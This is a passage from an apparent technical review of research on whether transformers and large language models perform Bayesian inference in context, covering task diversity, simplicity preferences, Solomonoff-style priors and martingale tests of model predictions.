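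Genewein and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian predictor cannot infer a task with a prior of zero. Almost every vector from the bell curve has a probability of zero under the list of training tasks, yet networks trained on enough tasks could learn these vectors from a prompt. A trained model may therefore give some weight to a task that was absent from its training data.

### Generalization that appears and then vanishes

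Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, repeated the experiment with lists of 2 to 2²⁰ tasks and tracked the error on new tasks throughout training. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, this error fell until the network did as well as ridge, then rose, ending between the errors of ridge and dMMSE. With 2¹² tasks or more, the network learned to handle new tasks and kept that ability for the rest of the run.

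Researchers call this temporary success transient generalization. The 2026 paper *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* reproduces the contrast in a simplified mathematical model, where the loss on new tasks rises during training if task diversity is low and falls steadily if it is high.

The order of events needs explaining. For a while, the network uses a solution with a higher training loss than dMMSE, and this solution happens to be the one that works on new tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation that is itself Bayesian. In their account, pretraining produces a preference between two predictors. The memorizing predictor has the list of training tasks as its prior, and the generalizing predictor has the population from which the tasks came. They studied three settings:

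- In the urn setting, the network sees a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorizing predictor works out which of the known urns is likely to be the source. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to every count, so that no type has a probability of zero.
- The regression setting is the same kind of problem as in Raventós and colleagues' work, with dMMSE and ridge as the two predictors.
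- In the classification setting, the prompt lists noisy versions of items with labels of 0 or 1, followed by another noisy version of one of these items. The memorizing predictor compares the last item with all the items in training and ignores the prompt's examples. The generalizing predictor finds similar items in the prompt and copies their labels.

Wurgaft and colleagues assume that simpler predictors have a higher prior probability, and that the evidence from training grows more slowly than the number of training steps N. With these assumptions, the balance between the two predictors is

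log odds (memorizing : generalizing) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is its extra complexity penalty, which grows with the number of tasks because the predictor has to store them all. A predictor's true complexity is the length of the shortest program for it. This can't be computed in general, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the predictor's code and data. They fitted α, γ and a third number, β, which sets how strongly complexity counts within ΔK.

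An example with invented numbers shows how a model can generalize early in training and memorize later. If α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10, the log odds after 2,500 steps are 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5, which gives the memorizing predictor a probability of less than 1%. The two predictors are equally probable at 10,000 steps, and by 22,500 steps the memorizing predictor has a probability of more than 99%. A longer list of tasks might double the complexity penalty to 20 and also halve the loss advantage to 0.05, because a long list resembles the population more closely. The crossover would then come at 160,000 steps, and generalization would look permanent if training ended before that.

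The network's output should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three numbers separately to each of 72 groups of 11 training runs, and it described the runs very closely. In regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. In classification, the average agreement was 0.92, and in the urn setting, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks, which memorized more, much as Raventós and colleagues had found for their small network.

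The fit has some weak points. In three classification conditions, the compression estimate was so far off that Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. Contrary to the theory, networks trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) did not fully memorize. Lowering the rate during training brought them closer to full memorization, but only under some conditions.

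The theory also differs from full Bayesian inference because its weights depend on the training data but not on the prompt. In the earlier example with known tasks w = 1 and w = −1, if the memorizing and generalizing predictors each have a weight of one half, a fixed average predicts 0.80 after 16 examples with x = 1 and y = 0.6. A full Bayesian would also use these examples to judge whether the list of known tasks was complete, shift about 97% of the weight to the generalizing predictor, and predict 0.60. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to prompts from the training tasks, where the two methods differ much less, so the close fit does not show how a network weighs its predictors when a user's task is new.

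Still, they respond well to the label "non-Bayesian". They argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions made. Once simplicity is part of the prior over predictors, the generalizing predictor can be the Bayesian choice despite its higher training loss. This preference for simplicity operates during pretraining and is separate from a trained model's preference for simple rules among those that fit a prompt.

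### Whether generalization lasts

The two groups disagree about training beyond the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network for up to two million steps and found that it kept approaching ridge when the list was long enough. Wurgaft and colleagues say their own results refute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to ridge during training but closer still to dMMSE. They expect that with enough training, the networks would eventually memorize the tasks.

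Both observations can be correct, since a network can approach two predictors at once. The disagreement is about what happens after the runs end, and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is consistent with either outcome. If the list of training tasks is so long that dMMSE and ridge make nearly the same predictions, ΔL is close to zero and the crossover time approaches infinity.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) propose two thresholds in the number of training tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Below the lower threshold, the networks memorized the chains without learning to generalize fully. Between the thresholds, they generalized first and memorized later. The period of generalization lengthened as the number of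 chains approached the upper threshold, roughly quadrupling each time the remaining distance halved. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that generalization lasts indefinitely above the upper threshold because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve the individual chains. If so, Raventós and colleagues would be right about training above that threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues about training below it.

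Aswadi and colleagues used a model's continuations to recover its implicit priors and posteriors over tasks. The threshold and transient generalization both appeared in these distributions for urns, regression and Markov chains, so neither effect is just an artefact of comparing average predictions.

### Training tasks that differ from the user's tasks

So far, the new tasks have come from the same population as the training tasks, but users' tasks may come from a different one. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) analyses regression when the two populations differ. It uses a simplified attention layer whose behaviour can be calculated exactly. The layer performs roughly one step of gradient descent on the prompt, with a learned matrix in place of a fixed step size.

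In their model, some coefficients vary widely from task to task and others hardly at all. A covariance matrix C records this variation. The error on new tasks has two parts:

error = e(training) + (1/d) tr(C_test 𝒦)

The first part depends on the training set-up and on the overall size of the test coefficients. In the second part, d is the number of coefficients, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix 𝒦 is large in directions where the training tasks varied little, so the error grows when the test tasks vary mainly in those directions. Increasing the number of training tasks can then make performance worse, because the network becomes better adapted to a training population that differs from the test population. This measure of mismatch also predicted how the errors of ordinary two-layer transformers ranked across test populations, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

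Letey and colleagues show that when a model has to learn its prior from a short list of training tasks, drawing those tasks from the test population is not always best. In one calculation with 100 coefficients, the variance of the test coefficients fell gradually from the first to the last. When the training list was short, the error was lower if the variance fell more steeply in training than in the test. A short list contains too little information to learn all 100 directions well, so it was better to concentrate on the most important ones. The benefit shrank as the list grew, and too much concentration raised the error. Letey and colleagues calculated this for the simplified layer and did not demonstrate it in full transformers.

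### Two modes in one network

A single network may be able to both memorize and generalize. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on dice rolls, regression and Markov chains. Three major tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks made up the other 10%. With enough minor tasks, the same network could recognize the major tasks and learn new tasks.

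Yan and colleagues looked for the two abilities in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They defined a task vector as the average activation for one task minus the average over all tasks. In networks with three known tasks, the activations were close to a weighted average of the task vectors. As the prompt grew, the weights in this average followed the exact Bayesian posterior. Replacing them with random weights moved the predictions towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, which is evidence that the network uses these weights.

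For new tasks, networks trained on a diverse set of tasks relied on directions in activation space almost at right angles to the task vectors. Yan and colleagues suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the prompt's benefit was lost. A loss of 100% means the examples no longer helped, and a higher figure means predictions became even worse.

| Setting | Task vectors suppressed: major tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
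|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Each intervention impaired one ability and left the other almost intact, while suppressing random directions had little effect. This is strong evidence that these networks contain two separate mechanisms. It also shows why labelling a whole network as memorizing or generalizing can mislead, since the same weights can produce either behaviour depending on the prompt.

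The shift towards learning new tasks depended mainly on how many training sequences each minor task had. When Yan and colleagues kept that number constant while adding tasks, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the network only delayed the shift. This fits poorly with Gibson and colleagues' view that storage capacity sets the upper threshold, although the two groups used different mixtures of tasks and may have measured different transitions.

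Evidence from twelve pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters was similar but weaker. On word tasks such as finding antonyms, the models' activations moved towards the right task's vector as examples accumulated. On unnatural variants of these tasks, the activations stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors in all but one model. Yan and colleagues saw a similar convergence when prompts contained a persona's statements, but they did not intervene on the activations of any pretrained model. The description also fails for sequences with nested brackets, where no short summary of the context is enough to predict what follows.

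### An unlimited supply of tasks from one family

The difference between the list and the population disappears if every training sequence comes from a new task. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested how precisely Bayesian inference predicts a transformer's behaviour in this setting. Its benchmark, "informed Bayes", is given the family of tasks and the prior over them, but not the task behind the current sequence.

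The simplest test used biased coins. One network trained on coins that came up 1 with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the more specific prior should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, and the networks differed by 2.293 bits. (A bit here is a unit of log loss, equal to the loss from giving the right answer a probability of one half.)

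A harder test used a different family of sequences, in which each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values and each value followed its own independent Markov chain. A predictor that knows this has to learn only two small tables of probabilities instead of one very large one. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 symbols, which broke this structure. According to the theory, a predictor whose prior still assumes the structure should have an excess loss of 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the excess loss was 2.299 bits for exact informed Bayes and 2.309 bits for the transformer.

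This result qualifies the encouraging finding from Raventós and colleagues. Their networks could learn tasks that were not on the list, but those tasks were still linear functions with coefficients drawn from the same bell curve. Feder and Urbanke's shuffled sequences broke an assumption shared by all the training tasks, and the model still relied on that assumption after a thousand further symbols. Similarly, a model might easily learn a new rule for sorting emails but persistently misread a user whose labels depend on something that no labels in its training data depended on.

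The network's size also affects which priors it can learn. When the assignment of pairs to symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came within about 0.002 bits of informed Bayes after 1,024 symbols. All the sequences were synthetic, and the largest network had 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh samples from a stable family, because the network then has no informed Bayes to approximate. Ordinary text may well be data of this kind.

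### What "the prior" can mean

In these experiments, "prior" can refer to the tasks in the training data, the population they came from, or a preference among whole predictors produced by the network's design and training. None of these has to match how much weight the finished model implicitly gives each task. Raventós and colleagues trained their networks only on a limited list of tasks, but above the threshold the networks behaved as if any task from the bell curve were possible. In the range where generalization is transient, the implicit weighting changes during training even though the training distribution stays the same.

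The last meaning, the set of weights that best reproduces the model's behaviour across many prompts, is the most useful for a language model. Counting examples in the training text is a poor substitute. Even if 80% of the people who labelled emails in that text had flagged the angry ones, the model's prior for the anger rule need not be 0.8, because it could also depend on how complex the rule is to implement, how long training lasted and how strongly weight decay discouraged memorization. The shop owner would have to test the model with calm refund requests to find out.

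Defined this way, a prior could just be a name for whatever a model does. De Finetti's theorem, which Aswadi and colleagues use to justify their method, rules this out for exchangeable data, whose order carries no information. A prior over tasks that generate such data can reproduce all of a model's predictions if and only if the model gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability.

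## Simple and complex rules that fit the same examples

The regression tasks in the previous experiments were equally complex because each had the same number of coefficients. Users' tasks vary more in complexity, and a complex rule can often imitate a simple one. For example, the rule "flag refund requests, except those on this list" is equivalent to "flag refund requests" if the list is empty. A model that can represent the complex rule can therefore fit the same prompts without the simple one, but Bayes' rule still provides a reason to use the simple one.

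### Why a flexible hypothesis can lose

Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second hypothesis contains the first as a special case. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten flips a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Under the second hypothesis, the probability of a particular sequence with k heads is an average over all biases p:

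∫ pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ dp = k! (10 − k)! / 11!

| Heads in ten flips | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 1.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 2.1 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |

Each hypothesis divides a total probability of one among the 1,024 possible sequences. The flexible hypothesis gives a large share to lopsided sequences, which leaves less for balanced ones. For a sequence with five heads, its best bias (0.5) gives the same probability as the fair coin, but its average also includes biases such as 0.1 and 0.9, which give the sequence a much lower probability.

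Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor. The ratios in the table hold whatever the prior odds are, so the effect doesn't require a prior that favours simple hypotheses. But it penalises only hypotheses with adjustable parts. "Flag refund requests" and "flag angry emails" have none, so four emails that fit both rules give a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Markov chains and half-empty regressions

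In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers show this effect within a prompt, using families of tasks in which the more complex family can reproduce anything the simpler one generates. This effect is separate from the trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues described for pretraining.

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols have no influence. Deora and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 300 symbols, drawing each from a new random chain that was equally likely to be of order 1 or order 3. They then compared its predictions on unseen chains with bigram counts, which record how often each symbol followed earlier occurrences of the latest symbol, and tetragram counts,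 which do the same for the latest three symbols.

After enough training, the model's predictions matched the bigram counts on order-1 sequences and the tetragram counts on order-3 sequences. The same happened with orders 1 and 2. The bigram and tetragram counts converge on long order-1 sequences, so shorter ones better show which counts the model follows. On these shorter sequences, the tetragram counts are unreliable, and the model stayed close to the bigram counts.

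For long sequences, an approximation shows how the razor works here:

log p(sequence | order s) ≈ fit − ½ Vˢ (V − 1) log T

V is the number of symbols, T is the length of the sequence, and Vˢ(V − 1) is the number of adjustable probabilities in an order-s chain. With two symbols, that is 2 for order 1 and 8 for order 3. On an order-1 sequence, both orders fit about equally well, so order 1 is preferred because its penalty is smaller. On an order-3 sequence, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T, but its extra penalty grows only with log T.

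If that advantage is 0.05 per symbol, it totals 5 after 100 symbols, less than the extra penalty of 3 log 100, or about 14. After 1,000 symbols, the advantage is 50 and the penalty is about 21. A short prompt can therefore favour the simple family even when the complex one is correct.

In the regression version, the complex tasks used all d coefficients (10 or 20) and the simple ones used only the first half, with no noise. When a prompt from a simple task has at least d/2 examples but fewer than d, a fit with all the coefficients and a fit with only the first half both match every example, but they predict different outputs for new inputs. The transformer's predictions on these prompts were much closer to the half-sized fit. This preference is justified when there are more than d/2 examples, because a function drawn from the full family would almost never fit the simpler form by chance,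 so a match is strong evidence for the simple family.

### The preference depends on the training mixture

Deora and colleagues also trained transformers only on complex tasks. A model trained only on order-3 chains used tetragram counts even for order-1 sequences, and the regression models likewise used all the coefficients. The architecture and training objective alone therefore did not produce a preference for simple rules. In the main experiment, half the training tasks came from the simple family, which makes up a vanishingly small part of the complex family. The trained model's prior therefore gave simple rules far more weight than they would have had if all the tasks had been drawn from the complex family.

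The model learned to use bigram counts even when order-1 chains, the simple family, made up only 10% of each batch. As their share rose, the model had more trouble learning to use tetragram counts, though larger batches helped. Very small models, with an embedding dimension of 30, learned only the bigram counts. Following a simple rule may thus reflect an inability to compute the complex one rather than a preference for simplicity. LSTMs needed much more capacity than transformers to select the right order consistently.

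Tests on orders not seen in training suggest that the model chose between the orders it was trained on and did not assess complexity on a general scale. After training on orders 1 and 3, it used tetragram counts for order-4 sequences. On order-2 sequences, its predictions did not follow the bigram counts and did not clearly match either of the other two. The relative gap between the best and second-best match was 0.11 for order 2, compared with 1.62 for order 1 and 1.07 for order 3.

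These experiments compare predictions with counts, which is less exact than comparing the predictions with a posterior over the families. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) introduces test problems for which researchers can compute that posterior exactly.

### First bit or majority vote

Deora and colleagues tested a pretrained language model, GPT-4, on labelled strings of five, six or seven bits. The labels could follow a simple rule, which copied the first bit, or a complex rule, which took a majority vote of three randomly chosen positions. In 50 prompts, both rules fitted all the examples but gave different answers to the final question, and GPT-4's answers agreed with the simple rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

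In the second condition, Deora and colleagues included only examples on which the two rules disagreed, so every label, as well as the correct answer to the question, was the opposite of the first bit. Reversing the first bit would therefore have scored as well as applying the majority rule. The test doesn't show that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule, so its answers to the ambiguous prompts could reflect limited ability rather than a preference for the simpler rule. The first position may also be conspicuous for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

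Models are less reliable at stating simple hypotheses. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models incomplete descriptions of invented categories and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. A model might propose that all rats are mammals and all squirrels are mammals, when the single hypothesis that all rodents are mammals would explain the same observations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Meta's Llama3-70B, but all of the models found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones, and they found the simplest ones less often as the category trees grew deeper. Eight worked examples from trees of the same depth improved results on the deeper trees, but examples from the shallowest trees made no significant difference. These results don't contradict the Markov-chain experiments, because predicting a label and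 writing out a hypothesis are different tasks, but they are evidence against a general preference for simplicity.

### Next-token loss as the length of a code

A more general argument starts from data compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so ten flips of a fair coin always take 10 bits. If the bias is unknown, the posterior predictive probability of heads after n flips with h heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Encoding the flips one at a time with these predictions takes 11.4 bits for a sequence with five heads and 6.8 bits for one with nine. These lengths differ from 10 bits by 1.4 and 3.2 bits, which are the base-2 logarithms of the likelihood ratios in the table (2.7 and 9.3).

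Prequential coding extends this to any learner. A sender and a receiver run the same learning algorithm T on the items sent so far, and the resulting prediction determines how many bits the next item costs:

L(D; T) = Σ −log₂ p(next item | T applied to the items so far)

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that this sum is the next-token loss used to train language models. The network acts as the learner T, and the model it fits to the context exists only in its activations. A learner that fits an elaborate rule to a few noisy items predicts the next ones badly. Lowering the loss across many tasks therefore favors learners that find short descriptions of their context.

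To isolate this effect, they trained identical transformers with two objectives. One group predicted new items, as usual, while the other predicted items already in the context, which rewards fitting those items closely but not predicting new ones. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the second group used high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the first found curves close to the true ones. The advantage of the usual objective was largest for short contexts and disappeared for long ones.

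The argument doesn't show that a trained model prefers rules that are simple in any absolute sense. A complete description of the data also has to include the learner:

K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Training lowers the first term on the right but does not directly lower K(T). Elmoznino and colleagues reply that a learner trained on many datasets can't just memorise one of them. But it can still store which tasks are common. If one task in eight is of a certain kind, identifying that kind takes about 3 bits, even if a person would need a page to explain it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the related point that low prediction loss does not show that a model weights hypotheses by the length of their programs. For example, the transformers trained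 only on order-3 chains minimised next-token loss but did not favour order-1 rules.

The argument also doesn't guarantee short codes for unfamiliar tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4o a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in which it had to predict the feedback for a new guess. It did worse than a baseline that used only the frequency of each kind of feedback. Even transformers trained on the game underfitted long contexts, and a small network trained by ordinary gradient descent did better on those.

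### Training on random programs

If the preference comes from the training tasks, developers can try to choose it. The most ambitious choice goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a prior over all computer programs. The probability of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

where the sum runs over programs whose output begins with x. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. A predictor with this prior makes fewer errors on a deterministic sequence than there are bits in the shortest program that generates it. No computer can calculate M exactly, partly because some programs run forever without producing the next symbol.

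Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, approximated Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of random programs. They used a programming language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained this way also improved slightly on tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers note that human text has an advantage as training data because random programs may give little probability to tasks people care about.

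Approximating an ideal prior can cause large errors on rare tasks. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 argument by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of the original. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) instead bounds how much accuracy an approximation loses. Suppose a predictor's expected log loss exceeds the ideal by η bits in total. Averaged over tasks according to the prior, its extra squared error is at most about 0.7η. On a single task with prior weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, that is about 10,000, compared with about 20 for the exact predictor, ignoring constant factors. Li and Teng show that giving an important but rare family of tasks a larger share of the training data tightens this bound.

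### A prior made of synthetic dynamics

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) chose a narrower prior and tested it on real text. Each training sequence came from a new random network of 8 to 32 variables that influence one another over time. Some variables changed at every step and others only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which created long-range patterns. At each step, the positions of eight variables determined one byte. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion of these bytes and no human language.

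They then tested it on Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean without changing its weights. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. On source code, it reached 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for the compressor PPMd. It also learned to compare three-digit numbers from 8,192 examples, with 97% accuracy when one number was half the other and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth.

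The model was not trained on any real language, but natural language still influenced its prior, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich selected the training configuration by how well it transferred to natural language. The model also needed a lot of context. Even with a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, its predictions were worse than those of ordinary language models.

This prior leaves out some sequences that a short program can generate, such as the binary digits of π. An ideal Solomonoff predictor would therefore learn these digits after a limited number of errors, but this model still did no better than chance after a million digits. It did well on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, another deterministic sequence with a short definition, where its loss fell to 0.04 bits per digit.

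### Simple rules and intended goals

A rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, even when simplicity is measured by program length. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same object differ in length by at most a constant c. This constant hardly matters with unlimited data, but with four demonstrations it can determine which rule is favored. Switching languages can change the prior odds between two rules by a factor of up to 2²ᶜ, which is about a trillion if c is 20 bits.

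For a language model, a rule's simplicity depends on how easily the model can represent it after training. A shop's staff may have a single word for "damaged on delivery, under 50 euros, first complaint". They can then state the rule for flagging such cases in a few words, while a model that has never encountered the word needs the full description.

Even when the user and the model agree on what is simple, the intended goal may be the more complex one. Suppose the shop owner wants to flag refund requests unless the order is over a year old. Suppose also that the plain rule, which flags every refund request, has a prior of 0.5, and that 20 rules with one exception each split the other 0.5 equally. The owner's rule is one of those 20, so it starts at 0.025, and the odds favor the plain rule by 20 to 1. Flagged refund requests about recent orders fit both rules, so they don't change these odds.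 With the earlier error rate of 5%, the owner's rule becomes the more probable one after two unflagged requests about old orders, but an owner who pastes in a few typical emails may not include any.

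## Testing whether large language models update like Bayesians

The odds in the email example describe a language model only if it updates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Small transformers trained on coin flips or regression can come very close to this. Large language models are harder to check because nobody knows their priors, so their predictions can't be compared with a correct posterior. Two methods avoid this problem by feeding a model its own predictions. One tests whether the model's updates are consistent with some prior. The other assumes they are and tries to recover that prior.

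### Predictions that should not move on average

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built the first test on exchangeable data. Suppose a prompt contains the items z₁ to zₙ and the model generates more. If the model treats the items as exchangeable, swapping item n + 1 with item n + k leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged:

p(z₁, …, zₙ, Zₙ₊₁ = z) = p(z₁, …, zₙ, Zₙ₊ₖ = z)

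Dividing both sides by p(z₁, …, zₙ) gives the martingale property:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

To reach item n + k, the model has to generate the items in between, so the right-hand side is its prediction for item n + k averaged over everything it might generate before then. The model's own output may change its predictions in a single run, but these changes have to average to zero across runs.

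Suppose a Bayesian predictor starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. After three heads in four flips, the probability of another head is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. If the predictor generates a head and counts it as data, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it generates a tail, the probability falls to 4/7. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3.

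Falck and colleagues use a clinical trial to show why this matters in practice. A company gives 50 patients a new headache drug and 50 patients ibuprofen. After seeing 50 of the 100 outcomes, the company has a language model generate the other 50, repeats this many times, and uses the average result to decide whether to stop the trial early. The generated patients contain no new information about the drug. If they shift the average forecast, the model has in effect treated its own output as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". The forecast could then also depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, although the trial's design makes their order irrelevant.

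Exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data requires exchangeable predictions, which always have the martingale property, so a model that lacks this property can't be doing exact Bayesian inference, whatever its prior. Having the property doesn't prove that a model is doing so, because some predictors that depend on the order of the data also have it.

### Coins, bell curves and patient records

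Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of synthetic data. The first was flips of a coin that came up 1 with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third was short patient records, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a fictional disease. The prompts stated that the items were independent draws from one distribution, so their order carried no information. The researchers tested GPT-4 only on the coin and patient data.

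Each model continued the data many times, usually 200. Falck and colleagues checked whether the average changed between the first and second halves of the continuations, and whether a generated value was more closely related to the next value than to later ones. They compared the results with the range a Bayesian reference model produced.

On coin flips, most models stayed within this range when the continuation was half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the continuation was twice as long. In a further test with continuations ten times as long as the data, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards 1.

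On the other data, models departed from Bayesian behaviour even on short continuations. With a bell curve centred on −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 passed these checks, but the variance of its output was 0.71, whereas a Bayesian's would have been above 1 because of uncertainty about the mean. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

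Falck and colleagues also tested how quickly uncertainty shrank. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the spread of the estimates. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the expected rate.

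GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the group, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have made them less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data improved its results, but it still failed some checks.

The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step, for instance by starting to imitate another kind of text, it has a 22% chance of leaving within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues make this point themselves and put more weight on short continuations. The failures on bell curves are harder to dismiss, although a decimal number takes several tokens, so it is harder to generate than a coin flip.

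### Bayesian updates with a short memory

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions of coin flips directly with a Bayesian's. Without any example flips, all the models favoured heads. Those without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. Showing the models example flips worked better than describing the coin's bias. Three examples improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

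Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 flips with a 25% chance. An ordinary Bayesian update, which counts all flips equally, did not fit the models' predictions well. A discounted version, which multiplies the existing counts by a number γ before adding each new flip, fitted them almost perfectly in some cases. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, which limits the combined weight of all flips to about eight times that of the latest one. For the instruction-tuned version, γ was 0.47, which lowers that limit to less than twice the weight of the latest flip. Instruction tuning also reduced γ for Gemma-2-2B but raised it for Mistral-7B.

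A Bayesian who suspected the coin might change would also discount old flips, so Gupta and colleagues have a reasonable case that the models' updates are locally Bayesian. But this doesn't answer the objection about exchangeable data. If a user pastes in twenty examples in no particular order, a model with a strong discount will base its answer mostly on the last few.

The discount doesn't explain the drift either. If the existing flips have a total weight of S and the model predicts heads with probability p, then after one flip of its own its average prediction is

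(γSp + p) / (γS + 1) = p

The discounted predictor thus has the martingale property without being exchangeable. A model could pass the test while hardly using its earlier examples.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but measure how much log loss these effects add. Suppose the Bayesian probability of a label is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 with the examples in one order and 0.8 in the other. Its average is exactly right, but a user sees only one order and incurs an average extra loss of about 0.036 bits. In general, the expected extra loss from a random order has two parts:

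extra loss from one order = extra loss of the averaged prediction + cost of not averaging

Chlon and colleagues applied this to two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger one. For sequences of four symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (They mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the models' predictions to prevent extreme losses.)

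The models were less Bayesian when they had fewer examples. The table shows how far the smaller model's predictions, averaged over orders, were from the Bayesian ones.

| Examples in the prompt | Two symbols (bits) | Four symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

On regression problems with one input variable, the gap was much larger, at 0.77 bits after four examples and 0.47 after 16. The predictions were still closer to Bayesian predictions than to those from a standard best-fit line, which ignores uncertainty about the line itself.

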